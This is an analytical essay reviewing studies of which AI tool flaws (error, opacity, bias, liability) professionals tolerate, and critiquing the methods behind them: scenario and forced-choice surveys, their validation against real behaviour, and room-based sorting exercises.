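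Some of the variation comes from which features the researchers included. Accuracy was not among the features that the Dutch surgeons chose between, so it could not have ranked first. Only three of the eight experiments included explainability, which was neither the most nor the least important feature in any of them. One included privacy, and none included who is responsible for a mistake, although professionals repeatedly raise liability when they answer in their own words.

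An experiment with members of the public suggests what that omission might hide. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the division of responsibility between physician and AI carried 46.8 percent of the weight in people's choices, explanation 27.3 percent and performance only 6.6 percent. But none of the AI systems on offer did worse than a physician, so people had little reason to choose on accuracy. The researchers say that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight.

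The Australian professionals also valued keeping accuracy at its current level, rather than having it reduced, at 111 minutes of their time, and having AI that assists them, rather than AI that works autonomously, at 32 minutes. The Chinese physicians, by contrast, put autonomy ahead of efficacy, but they were comparing two general statements, while the Australians were weighing a definite loss of accuracy against a definite loss of control. The Australian figures are probably the better guide to how much clinicians would give up for each, though they come from 82 people in one specialty.

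### Risks that people name themselves

People who answer in their own words mention flaws that researchers leave off their lists. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) described to 400 German anaesthetists and internists an imaginary program that would predict what treatment a patient who can no longer communicate would have wanted. Asked about the risks, the doctors most often mentioned dehumanisation (146 times), then over-reliance by doctors, especially inexperienced ones (55), and wrong predictions (46).

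Wrong output came only third here, probably largely because of the task. Most people do not want to leave a decision about continuing intensive care to a program, however accurate it is. The categories also overlap, since some complaints classed as dehumanisation were that the program would generalise from groups and miss the individual patient, which is also a reason to expect wrong predictions.

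*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, some of them practitioners and others researchers who worked closely with practitioners. The interviews covered why professionals do or don't use the AI tools available to them, a choice that comes before whether to follow a tool's recommendations.

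Workers named nearly every flaw on the list, and how much each one mattered depended on their occupation. An interviewee from medicine said that clinicians with expensive malpractice insurance would not want a tool telling them what to do "unless they're going to take the liability away". A legal interviewee said that conversations with AI systems are not confidential, so a lawyer who enters a client's information may breach a professional duty. A public-sector interviewee had asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different communities. It suggested a soccer game for Latino audiences and a bulletproof vest for Black audiences, but no longer did so when the interviewee repeated the test.

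The interviews cannot show how common these concerns are, because only two of the 16 people interviewed came from law and four from journalism. They are more useful for identifying flaws that the surveys should have asked about, such as liability.

### Flaws in reported incidents

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, looked for flaws in cases where something had gone wrong. They started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents supported mostly by news reports. With help from the language model GPT-5, they identified 286 workplace incidents and matched 214 of them to particular tasks.

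The researchers also had ratings from 202 workers of how AI should behave on tasks they knew well, and from 197 developers on the same tasks. The ratings used twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical. GPT-5 read the news reports and judged which traits the tool had shown and whether the incident would still have happened if the tool had shown the opposite trait. An incident counted as caused by "misaligned" AI if GPT-5 judged that the opposite trait would have prevented it and the workers preferred that trait.

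By this test, misalignment caused 179 of the 214 incidents (84 percent). The most common mismatch, in 59 percent of the misaligned cases, was a basic tool where workers wanted a precise one. In law, the typical problem was an imaginative tool that made up references. In human resources, it was a fast tool where workers wanted an explainable one, as with Amazon's automated system for dismissing delivery drivers.

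The 84 percent figure is less surprising than it looks, because hardly any worker wants an imprecise tool and most news reports about an AI error describe imprecise output. Nearly every such error will therefore count as a misalignment. The method also can't detect some flaws. None of the twelve pairs of traits covers privacy or workload, and a tool that adds an hour of work a day is unlikely to be in the news.

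The paper's other main finding is that 74 percent of the misaligned cases could be attributed to developers. Each case is a task within an incident, and one incident can involve several tasks. The paper assigned responsibility by comparing workers' preferences with those of surveyed developers. If workers wanted a practical tool for a task and developers preferred an imaginative one, the paper attributed an incident with an imaginative tool to developers. If both groups wanted a practical tool, it attributed such an incident to other causes.

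The paper's main weakness is that its 197 developers worked in AI, but it does not show that they built any of the tools in the incidents. Their preferences are evidence of what developers in general might want, but little evidence of why a particular company designed its product as it did. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that employers' priorities also shape designs, but the paper still describes the developers as having "deliberately designed" the unwanted traits.

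The rule may also count too many cases as disagreement. According to the paper, a case went to "other causes" only if developers and workers agreed on all the traits for the task. If that means all twelve pairs, and the groups disagree on each pair independently only 10 percent of the time, they would disagree on at least one pair in 72 percent of cases, which is close to the figure in the headline. That figure is also uncertain, because the paper's description of its method gives 293 cases out of 378, or 78 percent.

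GPT-5's reading of the news reports looks more reliable, since two researchers who checked it on 100 incidents largely agreed. But they were reviewing its answers, and might have agreed less if they had first classified the incidents themselves. The comparison does support the conclusion that developers and workers often want different things from a tool. Developers gave more weight to speed and simplicity, and workers to precision and explanations.

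### Whether opacity comes first

Opacity does not appear to be the flaw that workers dislike most, because it did not come first in any of these studies when workers had to choose. It came third among the Microsoft developers, and explainability and transparency were in the bottom three places among the Chinese physicians. Explainability was the most important feature in only one of the 28 experiments that Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed, and that one surveyed the South African public.

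Most clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads electrocardiograms, did not need to understand how an algorithm reached its decision as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some pointed out that there is no time to study an explanation in an emergency, and that experienced clinicians also rely on instinct they can't fully explain. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn an algorithm's weaknesses.

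The condition about accuracy matters because no tool is guaranteed to be right in a particular case. A clinician who disagrees with a generally accurate tool still has to work out whether it is wrong this time, and an explanation of its output might help her. This may be why nearly half of the Chinese physicians wanted conflicts explained, although explainability ranked low.

Several of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees objected to opacity on similar grounds, saying that mistakes are harder to spot without explanations. One from law compared a score for the risk of reoffending with an expert witness, saying that a defence lawyer can cross-examine the witness about the prediction but can't do much with a score. Interviewees were more positive about chatbots, which at least allow follow-up questions. But a public-sector interviewee was happy to ask AI for spreadsheet formulas without any explanation,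 because a wrong formula doesn't work.

So workers seem to dislike opacity mainly when it prevents them from catching wrong output. The 2026 Stack Overflow survey of software developers is consistent with this. Nearly half of respondents said they trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6 percent trust it for important decisions, according to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026, in Japanese). Almost 79 percent called it important or very important that AI-generated code and technical answers show their sources. That last figure comes from a rating question, so it is not comparable with the rankings, where placing one item higher meant placing another lower.

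### Flaws that annoy and flaws that stop use

Developers often complain about AI tools but keep using them. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use rose and trust fell in the previous year's survey, which had more than 49,000 respondents. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025), the most common frustration, cited by 66 percent, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite". In a year, the share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31 to 46 percent, while the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76 to 84 percent.

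The 2026 survey had 30,903 respondents in 169 countries, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026). TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2 percent do not use AI tools. Nearly all the rest do, but very few of them would trust those tools with an important decision.

A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software, found that 96 percent of working developers used at least one AI tool at work, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). Of the developers surveyed, 58 percent had to spend more time reviewing AI output, 42 percent spent more time correcting or rewriting it, and 38 percent struggled to get the result they wanted. Among frequent users, 76 percent said that AI had made their coding faster, which is probably why they put up with these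 problems.

Some workers may have little choice about using flawed AI tools. In a survey of 1,155 developers by the software company Atlassian, reported in Spanish by IT Masters Mag (*Atlassian*, 2026), 65 percent spent time fixing AI output that had missed the aim. But 60 percent said their organisation treats AI use as a sign of productivity, and 41 percent sometimes used AI more than necessary because they felt it was expected. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that workers find a tool's flaws acceptable.

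There is much less evidence about flaws that make people refuse a tool. Yu and Talwalkar's interviews address the question most directly, and the reasons they report often concern consequences for the professional. Lawyers may avoid a tool because of confidentiality, and doctors because nobody can tell them who would be liable. Poor integration with existing systems was another barrier, particularly in jobs where people are already close to burnout. The finding that 81 percent of Chinese physicians wanted technical details before deciding on adoption suggests that opacity can also stop a hospital or doctor from adopting a tool.

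Workers may also refuse AI for some tasks while accepting it for others. Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues found developers who welcomed AI for routine code but would not let it change live systems without human approval, handle sensitive data or mentor new colleagues. They minded losing control most when they would have to answer for the result. As one developer said of code review, "my approval puts my name on it". Others objected to AI doing the parts of the job they enjoyed, and better accuracy would not remove that objection.

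A study of conflicts can miss flaws that keep workers from using a tool at all. A lawyer who won't enter client data into a tool never gets a recommendation to override, so her objection doesn't appear in any override rate. By contrast, a developer who expects code that is almost right but uses the tool anyway has to decide each time whether the answer is wrong.

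## How forced-choice scenarios work and what they miss

Whether a worker accepts an AI tool's answer when she doubts it may depend on the tool's track record, the stakes and how much time she has. At work these often change together, so it is hard to tell which one made the difference. Researchers who write a scenario can change one detail and keep the rest the same. If they also give people only a few fixed options, they can count how many choose each option in each version.

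### Building a scenario study

Suppose researchers want to know when ward nurses would defer to an alert that contradicts them. They first choose which features of the case to vary, such as the stakes, the tool's stated accuracy, whether the alert comes with an explanation, and how much time the nurse has. Each feature needs at least two levels, such as "right in 70 percent of past cases" and "right in 90 percent". *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, an experiment with Swedish primary care physicians, was designed to use features that had clearly distinct levels and could occur in Swedish practice. It avoided any feature strong enough to decide the answer by itself, such as harm to patients.

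Four features with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, which differ only in the sentences about those features. A computer assigns each nurse to a version at random, so sceptics and novices are spread evenly across the versions, apart from chance differences.

When scenarios differ in several ways, researchers can't tell which difference changed people's answers, even if they assigned the scenarios at random. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, clinicians read one of three scenarios about AI, depending on the day of the month they were born. Birthdays probably have nothing to do with opinions about AI, so the three groups should be comparable. But the scenarios described different tools doing different jobs, so any of those differences could explain a gap between the groups.

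The researchers also fix the answers. In a forced choice, these might be "act on the alert" and "act on your own assessment", with nothing in between. A rating scale with an even number of points is similar because it has no midpoint, so people have to lean one way or the other.

The last step is to estimate how much each feature changes the answers. Suppose 800 nurses take part, with 50 reading each version. Of the 400 who read that the tool is right in 90 percent of cases, 220 (55 percent) defer to it. Of the 400 who read "70 percent", 160 (40 percent) defer. The effect of stated accuracy is the difference, 15 percentage points. Both groups have the same mix of stakes, explanations and time pressure, so those features can't account for the difference.

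The margin of error on this estimate is about 7 points either way. If the researchers had compared only two versions, with 50 nurses each, the margin would have been about 19 points, and a difference of 15 could easily have been due to chance. All 800 nurses also count towards the estimates for the other three features, which is why researchers vary several features at once.

An average effect can hide differences between situations. An explanation might make workers 20 percentage points more likely to defer to the AI when the stakes are low and have no effect when they are high. The average of 10 points would then be wrong for both. Researchers can test for such a difference, but its margin of error is twice that of the average effect, so they need about four times as many respondents for the same precision.

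### 128 versions of a decision

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) varied seven features with two levels each and used all 128 combinations. Four of the features were the stakes, whether a person or the AI made the final decision, whether data scientists or an automated process had trained the AI, and whether anyone could see how it reached its output. The other three were whether people would get information about its training and testing, about its decisions in other cases, and about its confidence.

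Ashoori and Weisz recruited 362 members of the public on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They discarded the work of 42 who had answered fewer than three of four questions about the text correctly. The other 320 each rated two cases, one about a customer's meal plan and one about a prison sentence. This produced 640 ratings, only five per version but about 320 on each side of every comparison.

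Respondents rated trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.4 when they read that information about training and testing would be available, and 2.0 when they read that it would not. An AI whose workings people could examine averaged 2.4, compared with 2.1 for a black box. Ratings were nearly the same whether a person (2.3) or the AI (2.2) made the final decision.

These results make opacity look more serious than it did in the workers' rankings. But the seven features did not include how often the AI was wrong, so respondents did not have to weigh opacity against error. The wording may also have made opacity seem more serious. Respondents in the less transparent versions read outright that no information would be available, and one of them suspected that somebody was "hiding something". At work, nobody usually points out that an explanation is missing.

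People trusted the process less in the prison case than in the meal case (2.0 versus 2.4), but sentencing differs from meal planning in many ways besides its stakes. Some respondents objected that past convictions reflect biased courts, and others that a machine has no compassion. Changing the consequences within one case, say from a month in prison to ten years, would have isolated the stakes better.

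### Three stages with 420 physicians

In *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024), US physicians in family or internal medicine read a scenario in three stages. At each stage, a computer randomly assigned each physician a version, and the physician answered questions before going on to the next stage.

The physician first reads about a 33-year-old woman. In one version she has symptoms of depression and may need an antidepressant. In the other she has symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and may need a referral to a specialist. The researchers treat the prescription as the riskier decision. The physician then says whether the patient is a good candidate for the antidepressant or the referral.

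At the second stage, the physician reads a description of a tool named MedAssist that is either five or ten sentences long. The longer version also covers where and on what data the developers trained the tool, and gives a standard measure of its accuracy. At the third stage, MedAssist either puts the patient in the 95th percentile for the treatment and recommends it, or puts her in the 52nd percentile and does not recommend it. The physician then makes a final yes-or-no decision.

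Physicians make their first judgement before they see the recommendation, so researchers can tell deferring from agreeing, as they can in the advice experiments. To keep the groups balanced, the computer sorts physicians at each stage by their answer to one key question, then gives each physician a two-thirds chance of getting the version that fewer people in their group have had so far. Without this step, a small group, such as the physicians who decided against treatment, could end up mostly in one version.

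*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often the physicians changed their decisions. The paper gives percentages, and the counts below were calculated from its odds ratios and confidence intervals. "Treat" covers both the prescription and the referral.

| Physician's first judgement | MedAssist's recommendation | Changed their decision |
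|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 67% (20 of 30) |
| Do not treat | Do not treat | 18% (6 of 33) |
| Treat | Do not treat | 22% (39 of 181) |
| Treat | Treat | 5% (8 of 176) |

The rows where physician and tool agree are as important as the rows where they conflict, because they show how often physicians change their minds for other reasons. Of the physicians who decided against treatment and received the same recommendation from MedAssist, 18 percent then chose to treat. The tool's effect is the difference between the rate of change when it disagrees and the rate when it agrees. A recommendation to treat raised the rate of change by about 48 percentage points among physicians who had been against treatment, while a recommendation not to treat raised it by 17 points among those who had been in favour.

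Ryan and colleagues suggest that physicians feel compelled to conform when a tool recommends action, perhaps because they fear liability if they decline. That may be right, but the scenario can't show it, because the recommendation and the score changed together. The advice to treat came with a score in the 95th percentile, while the advice not to treat came with a score in the 52nd, close to the middle. In the 2024 protocol, Kim and colleagues describe this feature as the certainty of the output. Physicians may have given more weight to the clearer signal. Separating the two explanations would require versions with a high-certainty recommendation not to treat and a low-certainty recommendation to treat.

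The 67 percent also comes from only 30 people, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 49 and 81 percent. Over all 211 conflicts the switch rate was 28 percent, so physicians usually kept their own decision.

The researchers also asked whether the physicians would have decided differently without MedAssist. Only 8 of the 30 said yes, although 20 had changed their decision. Ryan and colleagues think physicians were unaware of the tool's influence or unwilling to admit it. In the other group of conflicts, 48 of 181 said the tool had made a difference, but only 39 had changed their decision. So asking people how much a tool influenced them is a poor substitute for comparing their answers before and after they use it.

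*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ratings from the same survey. Neither the type of decision nor the length of the description significantly affected physicians' confidence or how much they thought the tool had improved care. The longer text raised agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but this effect was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.024 before correction, 0.072 after).

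Physicians with previous exposure to AI rated the tool's contribution to care 0.35 points higher than other physicians did, and Kim and colleagues conclude that medical training should cover AI. But the researchers could randomly assign only the features they controlled, and physicians' past use of AI was not one of them. The gap may therefore come from whatever led some physicians to try AI.

The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers invited 10,000 physicians and stopped in January 2024, when 420 had answered. They had switched from emails to letters after the emails produced only 35 complete responses. Of the respondents, 19 percent had used AI in clinical practice, and physicians who use it daily might answer differently.

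### Why researchers force a choice

Unlike separate ratings, a forced choice makes people give something up, and what they give up shows their priorities.

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, make this case for their survey of 596 members of the public in Singapore. Respondents imagined going into hospital and chose one of three AI systems that differed in six features. From the choices, a statistical model gives each level of a feature a score, its utility, and the weight of a feature follows from the gap between its best and worst levels:

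relative importance = gap in utility for one feature ÷ sum of the gaps for all features

Whether the doctor or the AI was responsible had 31.5 percent of the weight, explainability 27.7 percent, and testing for discrimination 15.9 percent. The quality of the AI's suggestions had only about 9 percent, which is less surprising given that the levels ran from "as good as a doctor's" to "much better". Toh and colleagues adapted the questionnaire from the Danish experiment, which also offered no system worse than a doctor and in which performance had only 6.6 percent of the weight.

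Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) forced harder choices in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Their 777 respondents were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered as people whom automated decisions might affect, and probably few had made such decisions at work. Each read about one of four settings: medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. In the pilot, respondents could say they had no preference between two goals, but the researchers then removed that answer so that people had to choose.

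One of the trade-offs was between fairness and accuracy. For a hiring tool, the four options ranged from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly incorrect. In the prison setting, 80 percent of people chose one of the two more accurate options, and so accepted moderate or strong bias. The figure was 78 percent for insurance, 75 percent for mortgages and 68 percent for hiring. Most of these people might well have called bias unacceptable on a rating scale.

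This doesn't show that four in five Americans would accept racial bias in sentencing for the sake of accuracy, because hair colour has no comparable history of discrimination. Bosri and colleagues also chose the word "favors" because a harsher word might have pushed people towards the socially acceptable answer. Some respondents relied on that mild wording in their reasoning. One said that favouring a group was better than marginalising it, although a tool that is lenient towards brunettes is harsher on everyone else by comparison.

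In their free-text answers, many respondents said that an inaccurate decision was itself unfair, so for them the choice was not between fairness and accuracy. Someone who chose the accurate tool may have thought she was choosing the fairer one.

### Answers that nobody offered

Forcing a choice works only if the options include what people would do. Suppose 100 nurses read a scenario in which an alert contradicts them. Given three options, 20 would defer to the alert, 24 would override it and 56 would query it. If researchers remove the option to query and those 56 split 42 to 14 for overriding, the result is 66 to 34 for overriding. If they split 42 to 14 for deferring, the result is 62 to 38 for deferring.

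The same first preferences can therefore produce opposite headlines, and both would leave out that most of the nurses wanted to check. The forced version still measures what nurses would do if they couldn't check, which is worth knowing for a night shift with nobody to ask. But the researchers have to say in the scenario that nobody is there to ask, because otherwise some nurses will answer as if they had already looked at the patient again.

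Most of the British cardiologists, who could answer in their own words, said they would investigate further. The US physicians could answer only yes or no at the end, although for half of them "yes" meant referring the patient for a formal assessment, which is itself a way of investigating further. The options also limit what respondents can rank first. Chinese physicians ranked five qualities that did not include autonomy, which they later preferred to efficacy.

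Asking only for a first choice causes a different problem. Suppose 20 people put three flaws in order, from worst to least bad:

| Number of people | Worst | Second | Least bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Opacity | Error | Bias |
| 7 | Error | Bias | Opacity |
| 5 | Bias | Error | Opacity |

If the question is "Which is least acceptable?", opacity gets the most votes, with 8 against 7 for error and 5 for bias. But if the three flaws are ranked, with 2 points for the worst, 1 for the second and 0 for the last, error comes first with 27 points, followed by bias with 17 and opacity with 16. This is a Borda count, a voting rule in which each option gets a point for every option ranked below it. The rule appears in *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*.

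When opacity is compared with each of the other flaws one at a time, 12 of the 20 people also consider it the lesser flaw. Those 12 votes would make opacity the winner of the question "Which flaw could you most easily accept?" too. People are split on opacity, while all 20 rank error as the worst or second-worst flaw. A single-answer question can't distinguish a flaw that a minority detests from one that everybody minds.

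### What respondents fill in

A scenario of a few sentences leaves out most of what a worker would know, and even a realistic case can give too little information to act on. In *Filmed Monologue Vignettes*, clinicians watched filmed cases and wrote up each one as if it were a real consultation. Although 93 percent agreed that the cases reflected real life, only just over half thought they had enough information to record the consultations effectively. One GP wanted more history and couldn't see the rash clearly in the photograph.

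Respondents fill gaps in a scenario with their own assumptions, as when the British cardiologists had to assume how accurate the tool was. Two nurses who would treat any given tool the same way may answer differently because they imagine different tools.

The assumptions can also distort the measured effect of a feature that the researchers varied. Nurses who read that a tool provides explanations may infer that it is newer and better, and defer to it more for that reason. The researchers would then attribute the whole effect to the explanations, when part of it came from the accuracy the nurses assumed. Stating the tool's accuracy in every version of the scenario would prevent this.

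Respondents also face no consequences for their answers. No patient deteriorates, no senior doctor is annoyed, and ordering an extra test takes one click. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives theoretical reasons to expect a gap between intentions and behaviour. One is that the link weakens when people run a high personal risk or have little control over what they do. Both conditions are common when a junior nurse contradicts an alert that her managers have told her to respect.

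### Whether scenarios predict behaviour

The best test of whether survey answers match real decisions comes from outside AI. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a short description of each applicant, with details such as age, origin, education and language skills, and voted in secret. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto showed 1,979 citizens of those municipalities invented applicants described with the same kinds of details. Their paper, *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015), tests whether each detail changed the survey answers as much as it had changed the votes.

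In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. How well the survey reproduced this depended on its design. The best design showed two applicants side by side in a table and let respondents accept or reject each. Across all the applicant characteristics, its estimates differed from the real effects by 2 percentage points on average and by 9 at most.

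Forcing respondents to choose one of the two applicants worked less well. The estimates were off by 4 points on average and overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by about 21 points, though they did reproduce the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. The weakest design with this sample described a single applicant in a paragraph. It looked most like the real leaflet and is probably the most common design in the social sciences, but it missed the penalty almost completely.

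Hainmueller and colleagues think the difference comes from how much effort respondents made. Of those who read one paragraph at a time, 72 percent accepted every applicant, as did 56 percent of those who compared two in a table. If most respondents accept everyone, no detail about the applicants can appear to matter much. A forced choice prevents respondents from accepting everyone, but it also fixes the acceptance rate at half.

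The choice of respondents mattered even more than the survey's design. When students and staff at a university in Zurich took the forced-choice version, their answers had little relation to the votes, and the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared. This is evidence against using online volunteers or medical students to predict what experienced professionals would do.

Even the best design underestimated the overall failure rate. It predicted that 21 percent of the real applicants would fail, but 37 percent did. Some respondents probably did not want to look prejudiced, which is less of a concern in a secret ballot than in a survey. So if a scenario study finds that 40 percent of nurses would defer to one tool and 55 percent to another, readers can be more confident in the 15-point gap than in either percentage.

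The Swiss result applies to AI tools only up to a point. Voters decided from a written description, so the survey was unusually close to the real decision. Teppei Yamamoto, who co-wrote the Swiss study, told MIT News that real decisions have components that surveys lack. A nurse's decision has more of these than a voter's, because she has a patient in front of her, colleagues around her and other work waiting.

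Medical studies have compared how physicians handle written cases with how they treat patients. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), trained actors visited 20 physicians unannounced and reported what the physicians did. The same physicians also worked through matching written cases. They met 76.2 percent of guideline criteria with the actors and 71.0 percent on paper, while their medical records for the same visits scored 65.6 percent. UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes a larger trial, led by John Peabody, with 116 physicians and computerised cases. The scores were 73 percent with actors, 68 percent on the computer and 63 percent from records.

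In both trials, the scenarios matched practice more closely than the paperwork did. But physicians in the larger trial worked through each case as they would a visit, taking a history, ordering tests and making a diagnosis, so the format was much richer than a forced choice. The trials also measured how well physicians follow good practice, and neither involved a machine disagreeing with them. Similar group averages don't prove that the physicians who did best on the scenarios did best with patients.

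*Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors in poorer countries do less with real patients than they say they would in hypothetical cases, and concludes that scenarios measure knowledge better than practice. The American physicians did slightly more for the actors than in the written scenarios, but those in the 2004 trial knew that an actor might turn up at any time in the coming year, which may have made them more careful than doctors who work alone with little oversight.

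Together, these tests suggest that scenarios are fairly good at showing which features of a case matter and what professionals know they should do, but weaker at showing how often professionals will do it. Scenarios about conflicts with AI therefore probably overstate querying, because conscientious professionals know they should look into a case further, but doing so at work takes time.

### Designing around the faults

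Researchers can fix the problem of missing options by offering "find out more" as an answer, then asking those who choose it what they would do if the check were inconclusive or nobody were free. In the invented example, this would show that 56 of the 100 nurses want to query, and how those 56 would split if they couldn't. A pilot with open answers helps find options the researchers haven't thought of. For questions about flaws, respondents should rank the whole list, and researchers should publish the full rankings so that readers can see whether the winner depends on the counting rule.

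Every version should state the facts that respondents would otherwise have to guess, especially the tool's accuracy, the time available and who is responsible for the decision. Basing the case on real data and clinical expertise makes it more credible, according to *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of vignette studies in health care. Researchers can then check how respondents understood the case. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* asked participants how realistic the situations were and whether the physician had used AI for diagnosis. Such checks matter, since only about 69 percent of Ashoori and Weisz's respondents answered all four questions about the text correctly.

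A questionnaire can't give answers real consequences, but researchers can make people take the task more seriously. The Swiss results favour showing two cases side by side and recruiting from the population being studied. Giving each nurse several cases also shows whether the same nurse answers differently when the stakes change. The researchers then need to shuffle the order of the cases and adjust the analysis, because ten answers from one nurse provide less information than one answer each from ten nurses. If a hospital records how staff respond to alerts, researchers could also give the scenario to the same staff and compare their answers with the records.

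It is easier to give an unpopular answer anonymously than when colleagues can watch. Anonymity didn't remove the tendency to give respectable answers in the Swiss survey, so researchers can also compare versions of a scenario. If the tendency affects every version about equally, it distorts the differences between versions less than it distorts how often people choose each answer.

Wording is the easiest fault to test, because researchers can vary it like any other feature of a scenario. Half of Bosri and colleagues' respondents could have read that the tool "favors brunettes", and the other half that it "penalizes everyone who is not a brunette". Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much of the apparent tolerance for bias came from the wording.

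## Asking people to answer by moving around a room

In physical sorting, people answer by moving to a part of the room, so the whole group can see each person's answer, which they couldn't do with a form. Suppose a facilitator reads 24 ward nurses a scenario in which an alert rates a patient as low risk and the nurse disagrees. Each nurse walks to one corner to defer to the alert, another to override it or a third to query it. The facilitator asks a few of them why they chose their corner, and anyone who changes their mind can move.

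Teachers often call the version with corners "four corners". The version with a line is called a "human barometer", as in the Centre for Public Christianity's *Human Barometer Activity*, or a "spectrogram". A line suits questions of degree. In a guide for health service teams, NHS England (2015) tells facilitators to lay coloured tape on the floor, with cards for "strongly agree", "neither" and "strongly disagree", and to allow five minutes per question.

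The spectrogram goes back at least to the 1960s, when therapists used it in psychodrama, a form of group therapy in which patients act out their problems. Psychodrama's founder, Jacob Moreno, came to it through sociometry, which the biographical note *J.L. Moreno, M.D* describes as "an observational charting of how people interact in groups". In *The Spectrogram in Psychodrama*, Kole (1967), a doctor at a US Marine Corps depot, describes asking group members to place themselves between two poles such as "logical" and "emotional". They then explained their positions and could move again.

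As people spoke, the group's understanding of the two poles became clearer, and some members moved because they now read the question differently, not because they had changed their minds. Kole welcomed this ambiguity because it showed how each person understood the words, and facilitators still welcome it. Aspiration's *Spectrogram* recommends deliberately vague statements, and Mozilla tells participants to interpret each statement any way they want. This helps start a conversation but makes the exercise a poor measure of opinion, because two people standing side by side may have interpreted the statement differently.

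### What a room adds

A facilitator mainly learns people's reasons from this exercise, and she can ask follow-up questions about them. Two nurses may both stand in the "override" corner, one because she thinks the alert is often wrong and the other because she would be held responsible for what happens to the patient. A form with fixed options would record the same answer for both.

The exercise also gets quiet people involved. In one of Kole's sessions, two or three talkative patients had dominated the discussion. The director asked everybody to line up by how comfortable they felt talking in groups, and a large cluster formed near the "uncomfortable" end. When this cluster and the other one took turns talking among themselves, the quiet patients were as active as the others.

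People can also see disagreement as it happens. In another session, a man was explaining at length how logical he was when two people near him moved halfway across the room. A questionnaire might have recorded their opinions, but he would not have seen those opinions change while he spoke.

Bryn Mawr College (2021) summarises an article that recommends spectrograms for social work classes because they encourage students to support each other. Like most writing on the method, the article treats it as a way to teach or bring a group together. Researchers who want to know how many nurses would defer to an AI tool need it to work as a measure.

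### What gets lost

People who must choose a corner have no way to answer "it depends". A nurse who would override the alert by day but defer to it at night, when nobody is free to help, has no corner to stand in. Forced-choice forms have the same problem of missing options. Kole concedes that a line cannot show a third or fourth pole. But he let ambivalent people walk back and forth over part of the line, and a facilitator could record both ends of that range.

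Facilitators seldom record numbers. CreativeMornings' *Thriving Through Change* describes an event in Philadelphia where creative professionals stood on a line of red tape between "AI will solve our biggest problems" and "AI will become our biggest problem". Most clustered in the middle. After they discussed their worries and hopes, most were still in the middle, and some had moved towards the positive end.

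The account does not include the number of people who took part or the number who moved. People who stood in the middle may have been undecided, or may have thought the answer depends on who uses AI, as one participant's comment suggests. Europlanet Society's *Physical ranking scales*, a guide to evaluating public events, warns that the exercise "can be difficult to quantify". It also encourages participants to talk to each other before they decide where to stand. This works as an icebreaker, but it means their answers are no longer independent.

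### People who see others choose

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked small groups of male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one student in each group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real participants gave wrong answers about 37 percent of the time in those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the lines alone made almost no mistakes.

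Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect. In 1996, Rod Bond and Peter Smith combined 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s but had not disappeared. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland and published the results in 2023. Participants gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, and paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25 percent. They also went along with the group on political statements 38 percent of the time.

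A room of nurses differs from Asch's experiments because nobody has planted a unanimous majority in it. When just one other person gave the right answer, Asch's participants made about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. So people probably feel less pressure to conform when a few colleagues stand in each corner than when everybody heads for the same one.

But even weak pressure can distort a count. Suppose 15 of the 24 nurses would privately override the alert and nine would defer to it. If three of the nine follow the crowd, the count becomes 18 to 6, and the share who appear to override the alert rises from 63 to 75 percent.

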